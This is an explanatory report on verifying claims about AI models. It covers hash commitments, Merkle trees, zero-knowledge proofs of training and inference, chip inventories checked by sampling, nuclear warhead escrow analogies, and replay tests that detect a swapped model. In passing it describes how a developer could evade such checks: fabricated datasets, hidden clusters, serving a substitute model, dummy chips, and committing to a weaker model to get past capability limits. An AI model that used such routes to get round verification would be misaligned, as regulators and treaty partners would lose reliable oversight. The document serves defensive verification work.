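# Tying Cryptographic Commitments About AI Models to Physical Reality and Declared Activity

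## What a commitment and a zero-knowledge proof establish

AI verification means checking a developer's claims about its AI models when the checker does not trust the developer and is not allowed to inspect the models directly. In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the developer, data-centre operator or state that makes a claim and must support it, and the verifier is the party that checks the claim, such as a regulator or another state in a treaty. Provers seldom want to hand over the evidence, because model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), datasets and training code are among their most valuable secrets.

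A developer can publish a short value that fixes a file's contents without revealing them, and can later prove facts about the file while keeping it secret. Researchers have built such proofs for separate steps in developing and using a model. However, *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (Balan, Learney and Wood, 2025) found no working system that links all the steps, from the raw data to the answer that a user receives. Even a system that did so would cover only the files that the developer chose to hash. Someone would still have to establish by other means that the developer uses these files and has no others.

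### Commitments and Merkle roots

A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256 standard. Changing one bit of the input gives an unrelated output, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same output. A developer that publishes the hash of a file has therefore committed to that file. If it later presents a different file, anyone can compute that file's hash and see that it doesn't match the published one.

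A hash used in this way is a commitment. Balan and colleagues define a commitment as hiding, meaning it reveals nothing about the data behind it, and binding, meaning nobody can open it to different data. Opening means revealing the committed data, or proving a fact about it, so that others can check it against the published value. A bare hash is binding, but it hides only data that nobody can guess. A rival who suspects that a developer trained on a certain public dataset can hash that dataset and compare the result with the published hash. Practical schemes prevent this by mixing a secret random string into the data before hashing.

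After the developer publishes the commitment, the verifier can issue a challenge, an unpredictable demand to open a chosen part of the record. The developer has to answer from data it fixed before it knew what the verifier would ask.

A single hash of a large dataset is awkward to challenge, since the developer would have to reveal the whole dataset to open it. A Merkle tree lets the developer open one entry at a time. The developer hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating the pairing until one value remains, the Merkle root. To open an entry, the developer reveals it together with the neighbouring hash at each level, and the verifier recomputes the path up to the root. The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, so for a dataset of 2³⁰ entries, about a billion, the path has 30 hashes and takes up less than a kilobyte.

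In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed that a trainer publish one such value before training begins:

h = H( H(architecture) ‖ MerkleRoot(dataset) ‖ MerkleRoot(w₀) )

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins strings end to end, and w₀ is the initial weights. The trainer can later open one batch of data, or the weights of one layer, and keep the rest hidden.

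### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets the prover show that a computation on committed data gave a stated result while revealing nothing else about the data. For AI models the statement has the form "I know data that opens this commitment and gives this output". Written out, the commitment c, the function F and the output y are public. The prover keeps the data d and the random string r to itself, and proves that it knows a d and an r for which

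Commit(d, r) = c and F(d) = y.

F can be almost any computation. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) presents a working system in which a model provider publishes commitments to its dataset and weights, and a user submits an audit function, such as a check for copyrighted works in the training set. The provider runs the function privately and returns the result with a proof. The prover does almost all the computation. For a small image classifier, proving one training step on one image took between 47 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision, while checking the proof took about 10 milliseconds.

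The statement needs the word "know". SHA-256 maps 257-bit strings to 256-bit strings, so at least two of them must share an output, and Balan and colleagues point out that anyone can prove this without being able to name such a pair. For the same reason, some file almost certainly exists behind any 256-bit value a developer might make up, so a proof that such a file exists would be worthless. A proof of knowledge is stronger because only a prover that holds the data can produce it. *ZKBoost* (2026) applies this idea to training models built from decision trees. Whoever produces a valid proof must know a dataset and a model that the training algorithm derives from it.

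Soundness protects the verifier. It means that no prover can convince an honest verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. In most practical systems this holds only against provers with limited computing power, which includes every real prover as long as the underlying cryptography is not broken. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), soundness prevents a language model's trainer from substituting weights it did not commit to, changing the declared architecture or training objective, or claiming a score on public data that the committed weights do not reach.

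The total chance of failure grows with the length of the record but stays tiny. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues count at most D + 4T hashes, commitments and proofs for a run with D training examples and T steps. If each fails with probability at most 2⁻¹²⁸, the total failure probability for a run with a billion examples and a million steps is at most about 2⁻⁹⁸. A dishonest developer has no reason to attack the proof, because it can instead choose what to commit to.

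Cryptographers also require that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement, a property they call completeness. In arms control and AI verification, the same word means that a declaration leaves nothing out, and a zero-knowledge proof does not establish this.

### What a valid proof leaves open

Suppose a developer declares one cluster of 100,000 AI chips. It publishes a hash of a model, a hash of the dataset on which it says it trained the model, and a hash of the training log. It then proves in zero knowledge that the committed model scores below an agreed level on a test of dangerous capabilities. If the proof is valid, the verifier knows that the developer holds weights that match the model hash and that these weights score below the agreed level. The verifier does not know whether the developer uses those weights for anything.

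A provider may answer users with a different model from the one it committed to. Customers who use a model over the internet see only its answers, so the provider could run a cheaper model than the one it advertises, which is the risk that motivates *zkComposer* (2026). Substitution is more serious when safety is at stake. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, explains in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) that the results of an outside evaluation may no longer hold for a modified version of the evaluated model. A proof of inference, such as the one in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), ties a single answer to the committed weights, but it does not show what produced the answers that come without a proof.

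The committed dataset and log may be fabricated. Any set of files can be hashed, including one the developer made up to show the verifier. Proofs of training show that the weights follow from the committed data under the stated procedure, but Waiwitlikhit and colleagues concede that their protocol doesn't protect against manipulation of the data itself. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues describe a similar weakness in training records. If the trainer alone produces every commitment, the commitments can be fully consistent with one another and still describe "phantom computations" that no chip performed. The same researchers call the opening hash of a run, taken alone, "a signed declaration of intent with no tie to physical work".

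The developer may also have trained a second model on the same chips. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, the whole cluster performs 10²⁵ operations in just under three days. If the declared training run lasted three months, a second run of that size would take up about 3% of the cluster's time, and none of the three hashes would change. The developer may also own another cluster that it never mentioned, where it can train other models.

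All of these situations are compatible with a sound proof. The failure is in the declaration, which is the developer's statement of its models, data, chips and computing work, made openly or as commitments. A declaration lacks correctness if something in it is untrue, as with the invented dataset, and lacks completeness if something is missing, as with the second model and the second cluster. The model swap can be either kind of failure. A developer that declares that its users get the committed model has made a false statement, while one that never mentions the substitute has left something out.

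False entries and omissions call for different kinds of evidence. A verifier can pick a false entry in a declaration and demand that the developer open or reproduce it. It cannot challenge a hash that was never published, so to find an omission it needs evidence from outside the declaration, about buildings, chips, electricity, network traffic or people.

### The four subgoals

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) turned this distinction into a framework that later work has taken up. It adapts the framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses for nuclear safeguards to AI computing. It tracks computing because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little physical space to trace. The framework covers large-scale computing, roughly the work of thousands of high-end chips over several months. The hypothetical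 second run falls within that range, since 10²⁵ operations would keep about 4,800 of the developer's chips busy for two months.

Baker and colleagues split verification into four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | How the developer in the example could violate it |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Declared work is accurate: models and outputs came about as stated | It invents the dataset, or says that users get the committed model when they get another |
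| 1B | Declared work has the required properties | It openly declares a model that fails the capability test, or a dataset with prohibited material |
| 2A | The declaration accounts for all large uses of the known clusters | It trains a second model on the 100,000 chips |
| 2B | No large cluster is missing from the declaration | It runs a second cluster that nobody knows about |

If all four hold, every large use of AI computing complies with the rules. If a use is in the declaration, 1A and 1B cover it. If it is not, 2A covers it when it runs on known chips, and 2B covers it when it runs on unknown ones.

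A zero-knowledge proof about a committed model belongs mainly to 1B, the subgoal that concerns properties. Baker and colleagues define 1B on the assumption that 1A already holds, so the strongest mathematical guarantee in the scheme depends on a fact that the proof does not establish. Other methods address other subgoals. For example, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that records incoming and outgoing traffic at data centres of around 100,000 chips or more. The device is intended for 1A and 2A, and the paper leaves 1B and 2B to other work.

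In this framework, a very strong check on one subgoal does not make up for a weak check on another, because a developer that wants to cheat will choose the subgoal where detection is least likely. Suppose a verifier would catch a violation of 1A, 1B or 2A 99% of the time, but would find a hidden cluster only 20% of the time. A developer that understands this has a 20% chance of being caught, and better proofs about the declared model do not raise it. Baker and colleagues call this an approximation, since a hidden cluster may cost so much that the developer prefers a riskier route, or the developer may spread small violations over several subgoals. For the second case, they suggest a safety margin, such as setting the threshold for each subgoal at half of the overall one.

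Some claims can be established with fewer than four subgoals. For example, a company can show a customer which model produced an answer without ruling out hidden clusters. Claims about what a developer did *not* do are harder to establish, and regulators and treaty partners tend to care about these claims.

### Rules that rest on self-reporting

The EU's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations for classing a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues observe that enforcement depends on trainers reporting their own figures, as it did under a US executive order that set a threshold of 10²⁶ and was revoked in 2025. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies that the Act may also cover models they never release. Those models are the easiest to leave out of a declaration.

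Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers still supply the answers to such requests themselves. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

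Limits on capability would raise the same difficulty. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want the leading laboratories to agree on these limits and to pass each one only after showing adequate safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, noted that the proposal leaves open who would check compliance.

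As a yardstick OpenAI favours perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th of N words or word fragments before seeing it, so a better model has a lower perplexity. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the sharing of such data but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on perplexity. The measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve scientific problems.

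A laboratory could commit to its weights and prove in zero knowledge their perplexity on a public text, much as in *zkLLMPoT*. But a laboratory cheating on a capability limit would want to look weaker than it is. It could commit to an older model and truthfully prove that model's modest score while running a stronger one elsewhere in the same building. To enforce the limit, a verifier would have to establish that no stronger model exists, which requires subgoals 2A and 2B.

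## Checking a hashed inventory against real objects

The simplest way to tie a commitment to the physical world is to commit to a list of objects and let the verifier inspect some of them. A developer lists the serial number and location of each of its AI chips and publishes the Merkle root of the list. The verifier picks entries at random, the developer opens them, and inspectors go to each location to check whether the chip is there. The developer fixed the list before it knew which entries the verifier would pick.

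Researchers in nuclear arms control worked out a procedure of this kind for warheads.

### The warhead escrow

The United States has asked North Korea to begin any denuclearisation with a complete list of its weapons, materials and sites. North Korea has reason to refuse, since the list would show an attacker where to strike if the talks collapsed. To reduce this risk, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) proposed in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* that North Korea commit to the whole declaration at the outset and reveal it site by site as negotiations advance.

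The researchers lay a grid over a map of North Korea, with points less than two kilometres apart. The grid has 7 × 60 × 6 × 60 = 151,200 points, each with its own leaf, or bottom entry, in a Merkle tree. They expect only 100 to 200 nuclear and missile sites, so nearly all the leaves commit to the statement that there is no site at that point. The coordinates of a point, written as 18 binary digits, give the path from the root to its leaf. North Korea would publish only the root.

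For a real site, the leaf holds the hash of a message with four parts:

- a random number from North Korea, which stops others from guessing the contents
- a random number from the inspecting side, which shows that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it
- the type of facility, its coordinates and its status
- the hash of a second message, which gives the numbers of warheads and missiles and the amounts of uranium and plutonium

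North Korea can open the first message and keep the second sealed until shortly before an inspection. Inspectors then use the coordinates to find the site and compare what is there with the figures in the second message. They can also tag the items with unique identifiers so that a later team can recognise them. Meanwhile, North Korea would agree not to move weapons between sites, because otherwise the same warheads could appear at two inspections. Satellites could be used to check for movements.

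An earlier version, described in *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017), needs no tags. The host opens the entries for one site, and the inspectors check that the inventory there matches. *Managing Sensitive Information for Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Glaser, 2021) illustrates this with a list of 16 warheads, each hashed separately. The host opens the four entries that belong to "Site C", and the inspectors should find four warheads there.

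In the newest worked example, *Verification Without a Treaty*, Patton and Podvig (2025) imagine a state that wants to demonstrate restraint without a treaty or inspectors. It has 300 missile silos and promises to load no more than 100. It publishes the locations of all 300, along with 200 hashes, each computed from the name of one empty silo and a random number. Every six months, a public source of random numbers picks one of the hashes. The state then reveals the silo name and random number behind it and shows commercial satellites that the silo is empty. To pick the hashes, Patton and Podvig suggest a random number service run by the University of Chile, which uses earthquake signals and public transport data.

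The state learns one day ahead which silo it must show. Patton and Podvig consider this too little time to remove a missile, yet they estimate that removing the warheads would take several hours and removing the missile several more. By those estimates, shorter notice would be safer.

In *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, Perry and Zhukov (2025) propose a system that does not require intrusive inspections. Each time a state moves, services or dismantles a warhead, it issues a new commitment and a zero-knowledge proof that the change obeys the treaty. Each entry contains the hash of the previous one, so the state cannot rewrite a warhead's history. Perry and Zhukov concede that any such system relies on accurate underlying data. They expect the American and Russian databases to be accurate, because a state that misrecords its own warheads may lose track of them and because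 foreign intelligence may expose discrepancies. However, a state with an accurate database could still fail to issue commitments for some of the warheads in it.

### How many entries to check

Suppose a fraction f of the entries on a list is false and the verifier checks k entries at random. Each check misses the false entries with probability 1 − f, so the verifier finds at least one with probability

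P = 1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 1% of the 100,000 chips on a developer's list are missing, ten checks have about a 10% chance of finding a missing chip, and 100 checks have about a 63% chance. About 460 checks raise the chance to 99% and reveal less than half a percent of the list. The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the list, so a list of a million chips with 1% missing would need about the same number.

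| Share of entries that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The table shows that small shortfalls take many checks to find, so the verifier has to decide how large a shortfall matters. In the earlier example, a training run of 10²⁵ operations used about 4,800 chips for two months. If those chips were missing, 94 checks would find a gap with 99% probability. As Shavit (2023) observed in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, the verifier needs more samples as chips become faster and algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. If chips were twice as fast and the run needed half as many operations, 1,200 chips would be enough, and the verifier would need about 380 checks.

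The formula assumes that the checks are independent. AI servers commonly hold eight chips, so inspectors might save time by checking all eight in each of 58 servers, for a total of 464 chips. But if the missing chips were removed as whole servers, the inspectors have made only 58 independent checks, and they find a gap just 44% of the time.

Repeated demonstrations can make up for small samples. If the state in the silo example loaded 150 silos instead of 100, 50 of its 200 entries would be false. One demonstration would have a 25% chance of exposing this, and 20 demonstrations over ten years would have a 99.7% chance. Patton and Podvig add that a state trying to restore the true number before each demonstration would need about 100 loading and unloading operations every six months, which others would probably notice.

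A hashed list may also name the same object twice, and the verifier cannot tell from the hashes, because each entry contains its own random number. Patton and Podvig guard against repeats by opening two entries in each round, but this is a weak check. If 50 of the 200 entries repeated others, only about one round in 400 would reveal a repeat. A zero-knowledge proof would do much better, because the state could use it to prove that no two entries on the committed list name the same silo. A developer could prove the same about its chips' serial numbers.

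Honest mistakes can cause mismatches. If clerical errors affect 0.1% of the entries on an otherwise truthful list, 460 checks have a 37% chance of finding at least one. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on how to respond to a mismatch, for example by checking a larger second sample.

### From the list to the floor and from the floor to the list

Picking an entry and looking for the object tests whether the listed objects exist (correctness), but it cannot reveal an object that has no entry. If a developer lists only 100,000 of the 102,000 chips in the building, the list passes however many entries the verifier picks, because every entry leads to a real chip.

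To find the other 2,000 chips, the inspectors have to start with the hardware in the building instead of the inventory. They choose a rack at random and read a chip's serial number, and the developer must open that chip's entry and show its path to the published root. About 2% of the chips in the building have no entry, so 233 such checks have a 99% chance of finding at least one. Opening these entries reveals little, since the inspectors are already looking at the chips.

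The warhead escrow allows the same test on the scale of a country. If the United States suspects a place, it names the coordinates and North Korea opens the corresponding leaf. With an ordinary Merkle tree, a prover can easily show that an entry is present but not that it is absent. In the grid, each place has exactly one leaf, so a leaf marked "no site" proves that the declaration omits the place. A special inspection would then have to establish whether anything prohibited is there. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start.

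The incentive weakens if the other side cannot tell which places to suspect. If inspectors visited grid points at random, they would need 75,600 visits for an even chance of finding one hidden site. The silo scheme avoids this problem because missile silos are large and fixed, and satellites can count them. A hidden data centre is harder to recognise from above, so finding one requires other evidence, such as electricity use or reports from insiders.

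Even inside a declared site, the test covers only the rooms that inspectors may enter, and hosts will want to keep inspectors away from secrets. Glaser describes a compromise from New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons. Inspectors accept every item that the host declares as a warhead and use simple radiation detectors only to confirm that the other items are not warheads. They never measure a real warhead, so they can't learn its design.

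If inspectors of a data centre likewise accepted the declared AI servers and opened only the other cabinets, they could miss chips that the developer had moved elsewhere and replaced with dummies. They therefore also have to examine the declared items. Under a limit on warheads, by contrast, a host gains nothing by declaring a dummy, because it would use up part of the host's allowance.

### Chips, seals and cameras

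The parties must agree on which types of chips to include before counting them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of verification mechanisms, covers specialised AI chips and excludes consumer graphics cards and ordinary processors. It leaves open whether the excluded hardware could also be used for a violation.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme that needs no new technology. States report their AI data centres and keep a register of the chips in them, and inspectors visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips is present. Scher and Thiergart expected the alternative, chips that securely report their own location, to take at least two years to develop. The obstacle to physical inspection is political, because states would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres.

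*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty with rules for such a register. The register would cover every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to submit the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips, and would update the register at least every 90 days. They would announce transfers 14 days ahead. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty body certified its destruction, so a state could not explain a missing chip by saying it had thrown the chip away.

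The developer need not be the only source for the list. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fewer than two dozen facilities made the most advanced classes of chips as of 2023, so a register could track each chip from manufacture to destruction. Records for older chips are poorer. Scher and Thiergart note that millions of AI chips already exist and that, to their knowledge, nobody has tracked them centrally. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has figures from licence applications and export filings. But *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cautions that these figures show cumulative shipments, which may differ from what is on site today.

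Inspections also fail when inspectors accept a false item as genuine. If they recognise a false item with probability d, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − f·d)^k.

If 1% of the chips have been replaced by dummies that fool the inspectors half the time, the verifier needs 919 checks instead of 459. If the dummies always fool them, no number of checks is enough.

American export cases suggest that this is a practical concern. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro with diverting at least $2.5 billion in servers to China. The group allegedly used fake equipment to mislead an American inspector (Choudhury, 2026, *Inside the $2.5B AI Heist*). By October, one of the three had pleaded guilty, while Super Micro's co-founder denied the charges (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). EconoTimes' *Five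 U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* describes court records of relabelled goods and an inspection involving 2,107 servers.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* mentions a defendant who posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. It recommends that inspectors check the identity of company representatives against names submitted in advance and take photographs stamped with time and place. These precautions make an inspection harder to stage, but they do not show that the object in the photograph is a working AI chip.

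A serial number is a weak identifier because it is only a label. Scher and Thiergart write that "basic serial numbers are not adversarially robust". They propose that each chip carry a secret cryptographic key or a physical unclonable function, which derives an identity from tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can reproduce. Inspectors could then challenge the chip itself instead of reading its label. This check depends on how well the chip protects its key from extraction, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips would withstand a determined state.

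An inspection shows only what was there that day. To extend the result to the following weeks, Scher and Thiergart suggest tamper-evident seals, which show that someone has opened a server or its packaging but do not prevent it. Cameras inside the hall would record any chips that leave, arrive or change places. Inspectors from both sides would also monitor the gates that all equipment passes through, as they did at missile plants under earlier arms control treaties. With these measures in place, a later team can check the seals and recordings and re-identify only a few chips instead of starting over.

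### Why a model file cannot be counted

All of these methods rely on facts about physical objects. A chip or a warhead is in one place at a time, so an inspector who finds it in one building knows it is not in another. Making a second one takes a factory, scarce materials and months of work, and an owner who gives it away no longer has it.

Unlike a physical object, a file of model weights can be copied by anyone with access, and the original remains unchanged. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a single drive. Every copy has the same hash, so when the developer opens its commitment, the verifier learns that at least one copy exists but not how many others there are. A serial number inside the file would not help, because a copier can duplicate or remove it. A developer also cannot prove that it has deleted a model, since it could show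 an empty drive and keep another copy elsewhere.

Inspectors can pick a model from a list of committed models and ask to see it, but for the same reason they cannot walk through a data centre and find every file to check against the list. But a copy of a model has no effect on the world until it runs, and running it at scale requires chips, which inspectors can count. To find out which model a developer really uses, a verifier therefore has to determine what the counted chips are running.

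## Tying the committed weights to the model in use

A provider can save money unnoticed by answering with a smaller model than the one it committed to. As Song (2026) points out in *FlashProve-Next*, it can also do so by storing the weights at lower precision (quantisation), skipping layers, or reusing an answer it gave to a similar request.

Accidental faults can look the same to the user. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions an evaluation of companies that host Kimi K2, an openly published model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. With some hosts, the model's use of external tools was only 61 to 72% similar to a reference version's. The paper also describes a fault at Anthropic that for weeks kept a model from choosing its most likely next words, so that Thai or Chinese characters appeared in replies to English prompts.

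### How a proof of inference works

Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. A proof of inference supports the claim that

y = F(W, x, s).

F is the model's architecture, which is public and fixes every arithmetic step. W stands for the secret weights, x for the prompt and y for the answer. The seed s is a number that determines the random choices the model makes as it picks its words. The proof takes six steps:

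1. The provider publishes F and a commitment to W.
2. A user sends x. The seed has to come from a source that the provider does not control, such as a random number in the user's request.
3. The provider computes y and all the intermediate values, known together as the trace.
4. The provider commits to the trace and hashes the commitment to get random challenges, which it could not know when it fixed the trace.
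5. It uses the challenges to combine billions of small checks into a few equations, and opens the commitments at random positions.
6. The verifier tests the equations and openings against the commitment to W, the prompt, the seed and the answer.

Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large matrices, and checking a product is much cheaper than computing it. To check that C = AB for matrices with n rows and n columns, a verifier can draw a random vector v and test whether

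A(Bv) = Cv.

This check takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing AB directly takes n³. For n = 4,096, the check needs about 1,400 times fewer multiplications. Proof systems calculate with whole numbers modulo a large prime p, and if C is wrong, a random v exposes the error with probability at least 1 − 1/p. Several systems use an extension of this idea, the sumcheck protocol, in which the verifier needs only a few openings of the committed matrices.

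Other steps, such as turning scores into probabilities, are not simple multiplications. For these, the prover can show that each input-output pair appears in a public table. The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) makes about 10¹¹ such lookups for one text of 4,096 tokens (words or word fragments).

Production models calculate in floating point, which rounds each result to a fixed number of digits. The rounding depends on the order of the operations, so the same model and prompt can give slightly different results. Solberg's system and several others therefore prove the computation of an integer version of the model. The provider has to serve that version too, because a single rounding difference can change a token, which affects the rest of the output.

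The integer version of a model differs slightly from the original. Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion weights, picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions, and its perplexity is 8.3% higher. Integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and school mathematics. When the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B answers 32 requests at once, it generates tokens at 79% of the speed of a conventional 8-bit version. Evaluations for dangerous capabilities should use the integer version, since that is the one users get.

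Song proposes leaving the floating-point model unchanged. Software records intermediate values while the model answers, and the provider later proves that randomly chosen blocks of the computation are correct to within rounding error. The chance that the sample includes a wrong block follows the same formula as for missing chips on an inventory. By default, the scheme guarantees detection only if at least half of the computation or half of the generated tokens are wrong. Lowering that threshold to a tenth would take 2,073 samples instead of 315 and about 6.6 times as much proving work. The prototype is still slow, taking 450 seconds for a proof with 153 samples on a model with only 0.6 billion weights.

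### What proofs cost

In 2024, a system called ZKML took about an hour to prove one run of a model with 81 million weights. That year, zkLLM proved one pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens in 803 seconds, after taking 986 seconds to commit to the weights. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer with zkLLM would take about 18 days, assuming a separate proof for every token. A provider can instead wait until the answer is complete and prove one pass over the whole text, because a single pass gives the model's prediction at every position.

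In May 2026, proving still took more than 1,000 times as much work as plain inference, according to *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In August, the start-up Attestable announced a speed of 53 tokens per second for Gemma 4 31B on one Nvidia H100 chip, for texts of up to 16,000 tokens, as noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which works with Llama 4 Maverick, a model that has 400.7 billion weights but uses only about 16 billion of them for each token.

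| System | Weights used per token | Tokens proved together | Chip | Time | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 392 ms |
| Sable (November 2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 23 ms |
| FlashProve (November 2026) | 16.2 billion | 24 texts of 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 9 ms |

Part of the gain comes from newer chips. Solberg reports a proving overhead of 41 to 50 times the inference itself, or about 90 times when compared with a faster, widely used serving program. Song reports that FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as a standard system takes to read the same text.

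The two newest systems in the table are Sable and FlashProve. A Sable proof covers a whole reply, including every random choice and the decision to stop. But it is not zero-knowledge, and about 19,000 proofs would reveal all the weights, so Solberg recommends it only for open models. FlashProve hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token per text, and it doesn't detect when a provider cuts an answer short.

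Proofs can also cover a longer piece of work. In *zkAgent*, Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) generated a proof for the full transcript of a coding assistant's run in 99.74 seconds and checked the proof in 0.28 seconds.

At these prices, a provider could afford to prove only a sample of its responses. Each day it could publish the Merkle root of a log of all its responses and let the verifier choose which ones the provider must prove. Catching a provider that swaps 1% of its responses takes 459 random picks, the same number as catching a 1% shortfall of chips. At the rental price Solberg quotes, a proof for a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents, so 459 proofs would cost about $29. The provider would also have to serve the integer version to everyone, since it would not know in advance which responses the verifier will choose.

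### Rerunning a sample

A verifier that is allowed to run the model can check responses without proofs. It picks responses from the committed log, and the provider supplies the prompt, answer and settings for each one. The verifier hashes the weights to check that they match the commitment, then reruns the model and compares the results with the supplied answers.

This kind of replay takes less computing than the original run. A model generates an answer one token at a time, but the verifier can process all positions of a finished answer in parallel. Karvonen and colleagues put the throughput at three to five times that of generation. Replaying 1% of all responses would therefore add about 0.2 to 0.3% to the provider's computing.

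The verifier needs access to the weights, the full prompt and the seed, and Song notes that customers of a closed model have none of these. A rival state would not get them either. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* suggests running the replays on isolated machines inside the monitored facility. Devices on the network cables would record hashes of the traffic, and the provider would keep the traffic itself. Later, the verifier would choose a random subset of the traffic for the provider to feed into the isolated machines, which would output only a result in an agreed format. The proposal treats zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature.

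A mismatch in a replay does not reveal its cause. A cosmic ray may have flipped a bit in memory, the checking software may have a fault, or the provider may have used another model. The proposal therefore calls for tests that identify typical false alarms before the system goes into use, and for an agreed procedure in which the provider discloses more and more information until both sides can tell an error from cheating.

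*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a middle option between fully proving a computation and rerunning it. The provider commits to the trace with a Merkle tree and opens the values along a path through the network. For Llama-2-7B, the commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full proof with zkLLM took 388 seconds. Checking the opened path took about 12 milliseconds. But each check covers only a small part of the computation and reveals the weights along the path.

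### Why honest reruns differ

Computers often get a different result when they add the same numbers in a different order. In the common 32-bit floating-point format,

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1, but
100,000,000 + (−100,000,000 + 1) = 0.

The format cannot represent −99,999,999 exactly, so the sum in the second bracket rounds back to −100,000,000.

A language model adds up billions of such numbers, and the order depends on the chip, the software and the number of requests the chip is processing together. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the network, other users' requests can influence which parts handle a token. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers ran one prompt 1,000 times through the same software and got 80 different answers, even though the model always chose its most likely next token, which removes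 deliberate randomness.

For a bit-exact replay, in which every number comes out the same, the verifier needs a record of everything that affects the result:

- the weights and their number format
- the full context, including hidden instructions and any results from external tools
- the sampling settings and the seed
- the chip type, the software version and the way the provider splits the model across chips
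- the other requests in the batch, unless the software gives the same result for every batch

Researchers at Thinking Machines Lab, an American AI company, showed in 2025 that such software is feasible on fixed hardware. If a provider uses it, any mismatch points to a fault or a substitution, and the verifier doesn't need statistical tests. But large providers often use several types of chip and change their software frequently, so Karvonen and colleagues expect verifiers will still need those tests.

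### Separating noise from a changed model

DiFR, short for "divergence from reference", is the statistical test that Karvonen and colleagues developed. Many serving programs choose the next token by adding random noise to the model's scores:

zᵢ = ℓᵢ + T·gᵢ

Here ℓᵢ is the model's score for token i, gᵢ is noise generated from the seed, and T is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice is. The program picks the token with the highest z. A verifier with the same seed generates exactly the same noise, so any difference must come from the scores. For each token, the verifier computes

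δ = z(verifier's choice) − z(provider's choice).

Suppose the verifier's run gives "large" a total of 7.31 and "big" a total of 7.30. If the provider's model chose "big", δ is only 0.01, which a small rounding difference could explain. If it chose a word with a total of 4.20, δ is 3.11, far more than rounding normally causes.

The verifier caps δ so that a single extreme value cannot dominate the average, averages it over many tokens and compares the result with a threshold. It sets the threshold by measuring how much honest runs differ on trusted hardware. If several types of chip are acceptable, it pools the runs from all of them.

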